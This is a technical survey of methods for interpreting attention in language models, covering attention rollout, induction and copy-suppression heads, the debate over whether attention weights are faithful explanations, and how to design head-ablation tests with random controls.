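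Part of the difference between the two studies comes from how they add up the context's contributions. Suppose a position's own token contributes a vector of length 1 and 57 other tokens contribute vectors of length 0.04, all at right angles. Brunner and colleagues add the separate lengths, which gives the context a total of 2.28 and a share of 70%. The 2021 study adds the vectors first, which gives the context a length of 0.30 and a share of 23%. The same layer can therefore look heavily mixed by one measure and mostly unchanged by the other.

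### Tracing attention through several layers

Attention rollout is a method for following this mixing back to the input. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, average the heads in each layer, mix the resulting pattern half and half with the identity matrix *I* to represent the residual stream, and multiply the layers together:

$$R = \tilde A^{(L)} \cdots \tilde A^{(2)} \tilde A^{(1)}, \qquad \tilde A^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(A^{(l)} + I\big)$$

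The entry in row *i* and column *j* of *R* estimates how much of input token *j* has reached position *i*. A variant, attention flow, treats the weights as pipe capacities and computes the maximum flow from the input to each position.

Abnar and Zuidema tested attention rollout and attention flow on a six-layer model that predicted whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each input token in turn with an "unknown" token and recorded the change in the prediction. In the last layer, the rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for attention flow. On a sentiment task with a version of BERT, they compared the methods with gradients instead, and all three correlations were between 0.09 and 0.14. The improvement on the verb task may not carry over to other tasks.

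The induction circuit shows what rollout leaves out. Suppose A is at positions 2 and 7, B is at position 3, and each layer has one head. In the first layer, every position attends to the previous one. In the second, position 7 attends to position 3. Rollout then attributes a quarter of position 7's output to each of positions 2, 3, 6 and 7.

Rollout doesn't account for the QK and OV circuits, so it gives A and B equal shares even though A only helps the second head find B. It can't show whether the second head's OV circuit copied the mark left by A.

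Rollout's equal split between attention and the residual stream is also questionable. It implies that other positions account for about 49% of each layer's output in BERT, whereas Kobayashi and colleagues measured 18.8% in 2021. Rollout also leaves out the MLPs. It gives the same answer whichever output one wants to explain, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes for image classes.

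In deep models, the rows of *R* can become nearly identical. In *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) found that the rows grew more alike with depth in models that predict a person's age from blood chemistry and similar data. When this happens, rollout shows which inputs have large shares overall, but little about which positions received them. Multiplying many such matrices can make the rows similar without any learning. Biccari and colleagues do not treat rollout as a faithful explanation of the whole model.

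Rollout has a further problem in left-to-right models. Abnar and Zuidema tested it only on models without a causal mask, and warned that with a mask it would favour early tokens. As an extreme example, suppose a model has 32 layers and each later position puts half its attention on the first token. Rollout then moves a quarter of the other tokens' remaining share to the first token in every layer, and none of it can move back. After the last layer, the other tokens together hold less than 0.02%.

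*AtMan* (2023) applies rollout to left-to-right models. On a question-answering dataset, rollout's average precision was 23.1, compared with 73.7 for the paper's own method, which changes the attention scores and measures the effect on the prediction. On images, rollout wrongly highlighted the last two patches, possibly because of the causal mask.

### Raising or lowering a logit

An attention pattern also doesn't show whether a head makes a token more or less likely. Copy-suppression heads, which McDougall and colleagues described in 2023, attend to an earlier token and lower its logit, as anti-induction heads do.

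The sign depends on the OV circuit and on the matrix that turns the final vector into logits. Let $u_t$ be the row of that matrix for token *t*. Ignoring the rescaling before the last step, the head's direct contribution to the logit of *t* is

$$u_t \cdot h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,(u_t \cdot f_j)$$

If a head puts 0.8 of its attention on B and $u_B \cdot f_B$ is 5, that position adds 4 to B's logit; if the product is −5, it subtracts 4. Two heads that differ only in this sign would have identical diagonals and identical weighted lengths. Contribution weights wouldn't distinguish them either, because those weights compare each value with the head's own output, not with any logit.

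A researcher can compute the direct contribution from the same run as the diagonal score. At each position in the second copy except the last, the researcher checks the head's contribution to the correct token, which is the next one in the input. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* uses a version of this measure that follows Olsson and colleagues. This version centres the contributions to the tokens in the test sequence, keeps the positive part, and compares the correct token with the rest. Keeping only positive contributions hides the difference between a head that does nothing and one that suppresses the correct token, so it is better to record the signed value too.

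The direct contribution leaves out everything that later layers do with a head's output. A previous-token head may contribute nothing directly to the correct logit, even though the induction head depends on its output.

A copying score based on the weights doesn't need a test input. The matrix $W_U W_O W_V W_E$ maps each source token to its effect on every logit, where $W_E$ holds the initial token vectors and $W_U$ has rows $u_t$. Each entry on the main diagonal is a token's effect on its own logit when the head attends to it. If the head copies, the diagonal entries should be positive and large compared with the other entries in their columns.

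Elhage and colleagues summarised such a matrix by the sum of its eigenvalues divided by the sum of their absolute values. This ratio is 1 if all the eigenvalues are positive. For GPT-2 Small the full matrix has about 2.5 billion entries, but a researcher can check a sample of tokens instead. The ratio is based on the assumption that the head reads the initial token vectors. This assumption becomes less accurate in later layers, as the vectors gain information from elsewhere.

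### Is the prefix-matching score enough?

Researchers disagree about whether to require one of these copying measures. Olsson and colleagues require evidence of copying, as does *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*. Doan, Hiraoka and Inui argue in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) that a high prefix-matching score is enough.

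Doan and colleagues infer that nearly all heads can copy to some degree, which makes it harder to separate induction heads from the others by their copying scores. They rely on a result by Bansal and colleagues, who removed heads from a model in order of copying score, starting with the lowest. The model's total copying capacity fell almost linearly from the first removals onwards.

This is a good reason not to search for induction heads by copying score alone. The score can still be useful once prefix matching has narrowed the candidates to a few heads, because the researcher then needs to know whether each head raises or lowers the logit of the token it attends to, and the attention pattern doesn't show that.

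*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* defines induction heads by copying, but its main text reports only the prefix-matching score, because that score and the direct logit measure are highly correlated. In one model with 125 million parameters, the best scores on both rose sharply at about the same point in training. This supports using the prefix-matching score to estimate when induction heads appear. But a high correlation allows exceptions, so a study that uses the score to identify individual heads could mistake an anti-induction head for an induction head.

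Doan and colleagues' description of their method is also unclear. They run Llama-3.1-8B on 50 random tokens repeated four times and average the scores over five such sequences. They first describe the score as attention to tokens identical to the next token, which is induction. A few lines later, they describe it as attention from each token to its own previous occurrence, which would select duplicate-token heads. A copying measure would help tell the two kinds of head apart, because a duplicate-token head that copies what it reads would raise the logit of the current token, not the next one.

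## The dispute over attention weights as explanations

An attention pattern shows where a head reads, because the head uses the weights in that pattern to average its values. Researchers have often made the stronger claims that high weights mark the parts of the input that mattered for the model's output, and that the weights show the model's real reason for that output. Both claims have been in dispute since 2019.

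Suppose a model classifies a film review as negative and puts most of its attention on the word "waste". This does not show that the model judged the review negative because of that word, or that it would have judged the review differently without it. The vector at the position of "waste" may contain information from the whole review, and the vectors at other positions might have led to the same verdict.

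*Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the debate, distinguishes faithful explanations, which are close to the model's inner workings, from plausible ones, which convince the user. Highlighting the word "waste" is plausible whether or not the model relied on it. Highlighting a full stop could be faithful, if the model forms its classification of the sentence there, but few readers would find it plausible. The dispute over attention weights is mostly about whether they are faithful explanations.

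### Comparing attention with other measures of importance

By 2019, many papers presented attention weights as a way to see how a model works. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this assumption in *Attention is not Explanation* and noted that one of them had made it himself.

They didn't study transformers with many heads. Their main model was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text token by token in both directions and produces a vector for each token. This vector can depend on the whole text. A single attention layer then gives each token one weight, averages the vectors with these weights and passes the average to a classifier. For a task with two classes, the predicted probability is

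$$\hat y = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t \alpha_t s_t\Big), \qquad s_t = \theta \cdot h_t$$

Here $h_t$ is the vector for token *t*, $\alpha_t$ is its attention weight, and θ contains the classifier's parameters. The classifier therefore averages the token scores $s_t$, weighted by $\alpha_t$, and σ turns that average into a probability.

Jain and Wallace used seven binary classification datasets, covering the sentiment of sentences and film reviews, drug reactions in tweets, the topics of news articles and newsgroup posts, and diagnoses in hospital records. They also used question answering on CNN articles and the artificial bAbI stories, and SNLI, a task that involves classifying whether one sentence follows from another.

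They compared the attention weights with two other measures of a token's importance. The gradient measures how fast the prediction changes when the token's input changes slightly, with the attention weights held fixed. The leave-one-out measure is how much the prediction changes when the token is deleted. To compare the rankings, they used Kendall's τ, the share of token pairs that two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.4 means the measures agree on 70% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

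The table shows the mean correlations for some of the datasets. Two numbers in a cell are the lowest and highest means among the predicted classes. The last column is for a simpler model, in which each token's vector depends only on that token.

| Dataset | Attention and gradient, BiLSTM | Attention and leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Attention and gradient, simple model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from film reviews (SST) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
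| Whole film reviews (IMDb) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes diagnosis | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions on CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| SNLI | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

Jain and Wallace don't treat the gradient or the leave-one-out measure as ground truth for importance. But these two measures usually agreed much better with each other than either did with attention, by more than 0.2 in τ on average. SNLI was the only exception.

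Kendall's τ counts every pair of tokens equally, so two measures could agree on the few tokens that matter and still score low because they order the irrelevant ones differently. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this but reply that such noise should also have lowered the other correlations, and it didn't. They still couldn't rule out close agreement on just the top few tokens.

The simple model in the last column also uses attention, but its weights agree much better with the gradients. So the low correlations probably come from the BiLSTM, which mixes information between positions before the attention layer.

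### Different weights with the same prediction

Jain and Wallace also tested whether a prediction depends on the particular weights the model computed. They kept the token vectors fixed, shuffled the weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the predicted probabilities. For many texts the change was small, even where one token had received most of the attention. For one negative film review, which the model scored 0.01, the median change was 0.006.

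They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones but changed the prediction by at most 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference between two sets of weights with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights with no overlap. For example, changing the weights on two tokens from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.9 gives a divergence of 0.37.

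For many texts, the search found weights that diverged strongly from the original weights, often by close to the maximum. In the negative review, the new weights moved the attention from "waste" to "was", and the prediction stayed at 0.01. Jain and Wallace argue that the two words can't both be responsible for the prediction, so a highlighted word is a misleading explanation.

The formula for the prediction shows how this can happen. If the BiLSTM has encoded the review's overall sentiment at every position, so that $s_t$ is about −4.6 throughout, then any weights that add up to 1 give a prediction of 0.01. Even if the scores vary, the weights can change in far more ways than in the proof by Brunner and colleagues, because only the prediction, a single number, has to stay the same, rather than the head's whole output vector. In an IMDb review of average length, 179 tokens, the weights can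 change in 177 independent directions.

The diabetes task was an exception. When the model predicted that a patient had diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the prediction a lot, and it was hard to find very different weights that gave the same prediction. Jain and Wallace attribute this to a few tokens that are very reliable signs of the diagnosis. In the formula, only a few positions have high scores, so it matters which ones the model attends to.

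### Removing the highest weights

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used an easier test. They asked whether the weights show which vectors entering the attention layer mattered. This test doesn't trace the vectors back to words, so mixing in earlier layers can't make attention fail it.

They trained six types of classifier on four datasets, with five or ten classes each. To test a vector's importance, they set its attention weight to zero and rescaled the others to add up to 1 again. Without rescaling, the average vector would have shrunk in a way that never occurred in training.

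Removing the vector with the highest attention weight nearly always changed the output more than removing a random one. But the difference in effect was often close to zero, even when its weight was 0.4 higher than the random vector's. In most cases, removing that vector didn't change the model's decision.

Serrano and Smith then removed vectors one after another until the decision changed. With a good ranking of importance, this should take few removals. They compared ordering by attention weight with random ordering, ordering by the gradient with respect to each weight, and ordering by the gradient times the weight.

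A small example shows how the attention order can fail. Suppose a two-class model assigns three positions attention weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their scores $s_t$ are 0, −1 and 2. The model predicts the positive class if the weighted average of the scores is above zero.

| Positions removed | Weighted average of the rest | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | positive |
| Highest weight | 0.20 | positive |
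| Two highest weights | 2.00 | positive |
| Lowest weight | −0.38 | negative |

If positions are removed in order of attention weight, the neutral position goes first, followed by the only evidence against the decision. The gradient with respect to each weight is proportional to that position's score, so removing positions in gradient order removes the deciding position first.

In the experiments, the attention order often changed the decision sooner than a random order did, but the gradient order was usually better. This comparison covers 16 models whose encoders combine information from several tokens. In ten of them, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order for more than half of the texts. In each of the 16, the gradient order needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did.

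The results depended on how much the models mixed information. Recurrent models that attended directly to words often kept their decision until a large fraction of the vectors had been removed. Models with convolutional encoders, which mix information only between neighbouring tokens, changed their decisions much sooner. In models without an encoder, attention was about as good as the gradient or better, although the gradient times the attention weight was often better still.

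Serrano and Smith conclude that attention weights are a noisy guide to importance. They warn that their method may not work for language modelling, where almost any removal could change the top choice among thousands of tokens. They also tested only the last attention layer of each model, and none of their models had multiple heads.

### Two objections and four tests

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accept the correlations that Jain and Wallace found but raise two objections to the experiments with altered weights.

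Wiegreffe and Pinter's main objection is that a model doesn't assign its attention weights arbitrarily, because training adjusts the part that computes them together with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace replaced the weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce the new ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that the new weights therefore don't explain what the model did as well as the original weights do.

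Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that attention can be one explanation without being the only one, so finding another doesn't refute it. They are not surprised that different weights give the same result in a classifier that reduces 179 tokens to a single number.

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests, and ran them on BiLSTM classifiers for six of the seven two-class datasets.

They trained the same model with equal weights on all tokens. If this barely lowers performance, the model doesn't need attention, and its attention weights are of little use as an explanation. The F1 score fell from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes, from 0.938 to 0.899 for anaemia and from 0.902 to 0.879 for IMDb. It fell by only 0.004 on the news task and 0.008 on the newsgroup task, so they dropped both. They kept SST as a borderline case, although its score fell by only 0.009.

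This affects how to read the table of correlations above, because the hockey and baseball posts had the lowest values of any two-class dataset. The general finding holds without them, since the BiLSTM's correlations with the gradient on the other two-class datasets are between 0.35 and 0.47.

The researchers trained eight more models that differed only in their random starting values, and measured how much the attention weights varied. On SST, the weights changed surprisingly little. On diabetes, the weights for patients without the diagnosis varied a lot between models, which makes the altered weights that Jain and Wallace found there less remarkable. The variation is also a problem for anyone who wants to explain a prediction by its attention weights, because another training run would have given a different explanation.

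**Frozen weights in a simpler model.** The third test uses a small network that processes each token separately and averages the results using fixed weights that the researchers supply. If the BiLSTM's attention weights pick out informative tokens, they should help this network too. The table gives this network's F1 scores. The adversarial weights in the last row come from the fourth test.

| Weights supplied to the simple network | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
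|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Weights the network learns itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Weights from the BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The BiLSTM's weights beat both equal weights and the network's own weights on all four datasets, though by very little on SST. This is good evidence that the weights are not arbitrary. It shows that the tokens with high weights are useful for the task, but it doesn't show that the BiLSTM based its predictions on them.

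**Adversarial training.** To meet their own objection, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete models to imitate the original model's predictions while attending elsewhere. For each text, the model minimised

$$\text{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

The first term is the difference between the predictions of the new model *a* and the original model *b*. The second term rewards a large difference between their attention weights, and λ sets the balance between the two terms.

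For each of the four datasets, the researchers found such a model, with an average divergence of 0.41 to 0.51 from the original weights and an F1 score within 0.01 of the original model's. On IMDb they increased the divergence to 0.615 with an F1 score of 0.905, but on diabetes a divergence of 0.646 reduced the F1 score to 0.690. The weights were harder to change than in the experiments by Jain and Wallace, who could find alternative weights for each text separately.

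The simple network usually performed poorly when guided by the adversarial weights. On SST and IMDb, it did much worse with them than with equal weights. Anaemia was an exception, partly because the adversarial weights there stayed closer to the original. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that the original weights contain something meaningful that the adversarial ones lack.

Another possible reading is that an adversarial BiLSTM moves the evidence to an uninformative word and then attends to that word. The simple network can't move information between positions, so the same weights are useless to it. In that case the weights would correctly show which positions the adversarial model uses, and would mislead only someone who assumed that each position contains information only about its own token.

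Neither experiment settles whether the original attention weights are faithful to the model's computation. Jain and Wallace keep the model but give it attention weights that it would not have computed. Wiegreffe and Pinter train a different model, and two models can reach the same prediction in different ways, each with attention weights that are faithful to its own computation. Both experiments do show that one can't infer from a correct prediction which tokens the model attended to.

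### What each side concedes

Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that alternative weights exist for some tasks, even when a model has to learn them. They say this should make anyone who looks to attention for the one true, faithful account of a prediction cautious. They also accept that the weights correlate poorly with other measures of importance.

Jain and Wallace concede that a prediction may have several plausible explanations, and that the model's attention layer might be unlikely to produce their altered weights. They still want a model to highlight all plausible explanations, but accept that others may be satisfied with one sufficient explanation. They limit their negative conclusion mainly to recurrent encoders.

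Much of the remaining disagreement is about what an explanation is for. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that if an explanation only needs to be plausible, the existence of alternatives is no objection, and researchers need to ask people what they find convincing. Akula and Zhu (2022) did this kind of study in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*. They chose only tasks where attention weights correlate well with other measures of importance, and tested whether showing people the weights increased their trust in the model and reliance on it. They concluded that attention is not suitable as an explanation even on these tasks. However, trust is an imperfect measure, because a good explanation of a bad model should reduce people's trust in it.

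*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argues for dropping attention when the aim is a faithful ranking of the input tokens. Researchers had already developed saliency methods for this purpose, such as gradients and the removal of tokens, so there is no obvious reason to prefer attention.

Later studies in the survey by Bibal and colleagues help explain the early results. Tutek and Šnajder found that in recurrent models all tokens have roughly the same influence on the prediction, so any attention weights give the same answer. When they trained the model to keep each token's vector closer to the token itself, the weights became more faithful. Mohankumar and colleagues found that attention in recurrent models often falls on punctuation, which makes it implausible as well as unfaithful. They proposed changes to the model that would make attention faithful.

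Sparse attention was another proposed remedy. Jain and Wallace had pointed to models that select a few words and use only those, which makes the selected words responsible for the output by construction. But according to Bibal and colleagues, Meister and colleagues found that merely training attention to be sparse generally lowered its correlation with other measures of importance. A short list of highlighted positions is easier to read, but it doesn't show which words mattered if each position contains information from the whole text.

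The answer may also depend on the task. Bibal and colleagues cite Vashishth and colleagues, who found that when the input is a single text to classify, attention works much like a gate that scales each token's vector. They argue that its weights then can't be interpreted as an explanation. All the tests by Wiegreffe and Pinter, and most of those by Jain and Wallace, used such tasks.

Some researchers also defend using attention as part of an explanation. Bibal and colleagues report a proof by Ethayarajh and Jurafsky that attention weights are not Shapley values, which divide a result among its contributors according to what each one adds on average. Attention flow, Abnar and Zuidema's method for tracing weights through several layers, does produce Shapley values. This gives attention flow a clearer meaning than raw weights, but doesn't make it faithful, because the relevance of a Shapley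 value depends on the quantity being divided.

Bibal and colleagues also separate local explanations, which account for one decision, from global ones, which describe a model's general behaviour. They cite work on BERT and GPT-2 in which particular heads attend to particular parts of speech or grammatical relations, and accept attention as a global explanation in those cases. An induction score is also a global explanation. It describes what a head tends to do on a certain kind of input, but doesn't explain why the model predicted a particular word in a particular text.

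### From one row of weights to many heads

The recurrent classifiers had one row of attention weights per text and based their prediction only on the resulting average. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, so a text of 100 tokens produces 14,400 rows. The residual stream and the MLPs also contribute to the output, so no single row determines it.

Mixing between positions is still a problem in transformers, and redundancy probably is too, since several heads can copy the same token. The calculation that left 177 free directions does not apply directly to language models, because it assumed that only one number had to stay the same. A language model produces a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and later layers may use a head's output in ways that don't show in the current prediction.

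Testing on repeated random tokens avoids some of the difficulties of testing on film reviews, because the researcher knows which position is useful to read from. The researcher still has to ablate a head that reads from that position to test whether the model needs it.

### Pushing attention toward function words

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) tested whether changing attention changes the behaviour of language models. They used GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-3.2. They hypothesised that articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, which they call function tokens, help a model carry information across a sentence.

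They added a constant δ to the attention score of every function token, in all heads and layers, before the softmax. The values of δ ranged from 0 to 2. To check that attention had moved, they measured the average weight on function tokens five positions back. At δ = 2, it rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT (16%) and from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in the smaller LLaMA model (24%). The percentages, which the paper highlights, are relative increases in a small average weight, not shares of the model's total attention.

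The increases are surprisingly small for such a large δ. If function tokens held a share *p* of a row's attention before the change, the weight on each of them is multiplied by

$$\frac{e^{\delta}}{1 + p\,(e^{\delta}-1)}$$

At δ = 2 and *p* = 0.35, each function token's weight would more than double. The increase would be as small as 16% to 24% only if function tokens already held about four-fifths of the attention. OPT's starting value also equals the average over all tokens at this distance in another of the paper's experiments. The check may therefore have included other tokens, whose weights must have fallen. If so, the intervention moved more attention than the figures show.

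The effects on the models were small or inconsistent:

| Model | Random seeds | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 | none; largest improvement 0.33 percentage points |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | up to 2.82 points better at short distances, up to 1.53 worse at longer ones |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2 | none |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 2 | up to 5.03 points worse |

Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention describes what a model does but doesn't cause it. Their evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Finding no effect in the smaller LLaMA model is weak evidence with only two seeds, and they call the harm in the larger one preliminary. They verified the shift in attention only at a distance of five tokens but measured effects at up to 90. They also report the outcome as a change in "degradation" without defining the word for this experiment. Elsewhere in the paper, it refers both to the decline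 of attention with distance and to a loss of prediction accuracy.

In another experiment, Dangal and Shakya gave the models four facts about invented names and tested whether the right name ranked above the other three. With the fact 80 tokens back, OPT succeeded in 84% of trials, the smaller LLaMA model in 58.5% and GPT-2 in 10%, where chance is 25%. Between 5 and 80 tokens back, average attention falls by 82% in OPT, 90% in LLaMA and 92% in GPT-2, so the model whose attention declines least retrieves best. Dangal and Shakya write that the retrieval results run against what the decline of attention would predict, but their own figures fit that prediction. Three models are too few to establish a link in either direction.

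Comparing distances within a model gives a better argument for their view. OPT's success rate rose from 36% at 10 tokens to 84% at 80, although its average attention fell over the same range. But the spacing between the facts also changed with the distance, which may account for some of the rise.

Even a clean null result would apply only to this kind of intervention. Adding the same constant in every head disturbs both heads that use function tokens and heads that don't, and their effects could cancel. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection also applies, because the rest of the model never learned to work with the altered weights. The experiment is a good reason not to treat attention averaged over all heads as a measure of importance, but it reveals little about a single head whose function is already known.

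### Finding the passage that a model used

Most tests of faithfulness have no correct explanation to compare with. In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) constructed cases where the correct explanation is known. In one example, the question is where the football club Newport County has its headquarters. The model's own answer is Newport, but a passage in the prompt places the headquarters in Ankara. If the model answers "Ankara", it must have used the passage, so a good method should highlight that passage.

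The researchers used four arrangements: one passage that contradicts the model's knowledge, one irrelevant passage that contains a wrong answer, two contradictory passages with different answers, and one irrelevant passage with one contradictory passage. They also reversed the order of the two passages to detect a preference for earlier or later text. With five language models and four datasets, they compared four methods of scoring tokens:

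- Feature ablation masks each token and measures the change in the probability of the answer.
- Integrated gradients is a method based on gradients.
- Attention visualisation uses self-attention weights as importance scores.
- MechLight, their own adaptation, uses the weights of attention heads that are important for drawing on the context.

One of their measures compares how highly a method ranks a passage's tokens when the model used the passage and when it answered from memory. If the average rank among the highlighted tokens is 4 in the first case and 7 in the second, the margin is 3. If the margin is zero, one can't tell from the ranks whether the model used the passage. Other measures test whether the highlights predict the source of the answer and whether the answer token ranks first.

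MechLight performed best in all four arrangements, while plain attention and integrated gradients performed poorly in most of them. The poor results for integrated gradients, a widely used saliency method, complicate the advice in *The elephant in the interpretability room* to use saliency methods instead of attention. MechLight and plain attention both start from attention weights, so the difference between their results suggests that the choice of heads matters a lot.

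All four methods became less accurate as the passages got longer, and all had a positional bias when there were two passages. Feature ablation and integrated gradients tended to favour the later passage, while the two attention methods tended to favour the earlier one. Sun and colleagues therefore don't regard any of them as reliable enough for long inputs.

The test also suits heads that copy, because the answer appears word for word in the passage and a head that attends to the token it copies will attend to the answer. This is close to the case of an induction head, and it supports using the weights of selected heads to locate copied text. If the model has to work out the answer from several sentences, there may be no single token for such a head to attend to.

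## Testing whether the selected heads matter

A head can attend to the right token and raise its logit without the model depending on it. Another head may do the same job, or later layers may cancel what the head writes. A thorough ablation test has four steps:

1. Choose a task on which the heads should matter, and a measure of success.
2. Ablate the shortlisted heads together, then one at a time.
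3. Ablate the same number of other heads in the same layers, with several random draws.
4. Keep the heads, but block the attention entries that make up the suspected pattern.

### The task and the measure

A simple first test is to ablate the shortlisted heads and measure the loss on the second copy of a repeated random block. If the shortlist contains the heads that do the copying, the loss should rise to nearly its level on the first copy. This doesn't show that the heads matter for anything else, so many studies use few-shot prompts, which contain several solved examples followed by a new question. Researchers call a model's ability to benefit from such examples in-context learning.

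Olsson and colleagues use the same term, in-context learning, for the drop in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. This drop can grow even when an ablation makes the model worse. Suppose the loss is 4.0 at the 50th token and 3.6 at the 500th, a drop of 0.4. If ablating a head raises the losses to 4.5 and 3.9, the drop grows to 0.6. Olsson and colleagues found that ablating most heads other than induction heads seemed to increase in-context learning by this measure. They suggest that a model can predict some tokens from either general knowledge or the earlier text, so when an ablation damages the general knowledge, the earlier text improves the predictions more.

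Accuracy has a different weakness. It changes only when a different answer gets the highest logit. In one of Xu's experiments on OLMoE, ablating five heads reduced the average lead of the correct name over the wrong one from 3.95 logits to 0.95, but accuracy hardly changed. It is therefore better to report the logit difference as well.

### What to put in the head's place

Mean ablation replaces a head's output with its average over a set of reference texts. The choice between mean and zero ablation matters most for heads that write nearly the same vector everywhere, such as a head that mostly attends to the start token. Suppose such a head's output along some direction averages 10 and always stays between 9 and 11. Zero ablation changes it by about 10, and mean ablation changes it by at most 1. Training adjusted the later layers to values near 10, so zero ablation could worsen the model's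 predictions even if the head carries no information about the text.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025) chose mean ablation for this reason in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*. Their conclusions also held when they used zero ablation or replaced each head's output with that of another head chosen at random. Xu used zero ablation in *Spectral Probe-Circuits* and mean ablation in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, so the effect sizes in the two papers are not directly comparable.

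Mean ablation removes only what varies among the reference texts. If they are all prompts to translate into French, a head that signals "translate into French" will still do so after the ablation. Xu averaged over the test prompts, which follow a single template for each task, so the ablated heads kept whatever the template contributed. Crosbie and Shutova avoided this in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) by averaging over 500 samples of unrelated text. The choice of replacement is also central to causal scrubbing, which tests more detailed claims about what a head does.

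### Matched-random controls

Some layers are more sensitive to ablation than others, so a matched-random control ablates the same number of heads in each layer as the shortlist has there, chosen at random from the heads not on the shortlist.

Xu ablated attention heads in a 51-million-parameter model trained on children's stories and a small retrieval task. Each prompt in this task mentions a secret code, continues with other text and then asks for the code. Ablating four heads in the first layer lowered accuracy on the task from about 0.96 to 0.20. Ablating four random heads in the same layer or ten random heads in later layers had no effect. Xu trained the model six times from different random starting values. All six versions learned the task, but each used different heads, so a shortlist from one version isn't valid for another.

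Xu also recommends ablating every head in the affected layers to get an upper limit for the effect. If ablating a shortlist of four heads does nearly as much damage, the shortlist probably contains most of the heads that matter in those layers.

A single random draw of control heads can be misleading. Xu gave Pythia 1B the start of an ordered series, such as days of the week, and ablated five heads that scored high for attention to the latest item. Accuracy fell by 38 percentage points. Ablating one such draw lowered accuracy by only 3.4 points, so ablating the selected heads seemed about eleven times as harmful. But over ten draws, the average drop was 21.0 points, with a standard deviation of 29.5, and one draw lowered accuracy by 73 points. Xu attributes the large spread to the first layer, which processes the input, but none of the five selected heads in Pythia is in that layer.

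The number of draws also limits how strong the evidence can be. A shortlist that is no better than random has a one-in-eleven chance of doing more damage than any of the ten control draws. Reducing this chance to 5% takes 19 draws, and reducing it to 1% takes 99.

Control heads matched by layer can still differ from the shortlisted heads in other ways. In models where most heads are sink heads, a random draw will consist mostly of heads with small outputs, so almost any set of active heads would look important by comparison. A stricter control would use heads whose outputs have about the same norm as those of the shortlisted heads.

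### Evidence that induction heads matter

In small models without MLPs, Olsson and colleagues found that removing induction heads reduced in-context learning, as measured by the drop in loss. They kept all attention patterns fixed during the ablation, which makes such a model almost linear. The effect of removing a head therefore measures its contribution well. This doesn't hold for models with MLPs, where the effect of removing two heads can differ from the sum of their separate effects.

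Crosbie and Shutova tested few-shot accuracy in two much larger models, Llama-3-8B with 1,024 heads and InternLM2-20B with 2,304. They scored every head on repeated random tokens and ablated the top 1% or 3%, about 10 or 31 heads in Llama. They averaged the matched-random control over three draws.

In one task, the examples label letter sequences such as X H X H as "Foo" and random letters as "Bar". In another, a fruit followed by an animal is "Foo", and a piece of furniture followed by a profession is "Bar". The prompts leave out examples that share a word with the question, so finding an exact match for the word pair isn't enough. Without examples, both models perform at about the level of guessing. The table shows accuracy in percent:

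| Model and task | Intact | Top 1% ablated | Random 1% ablated | Top 3% ablated | Random 3% ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, repeated letters, 10 examples | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama, word pairs, 10 examples | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| Llama, word pairs with four labels, 20 examples | 78.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 | 40.8 | 71.4 |
| InternLM2, repeated letters, 10 examples | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
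| InternLM2, word pairs with four labels, 20 examples | 77.3 | 67.9 | 76.8 | 41.3 | 73.1 |

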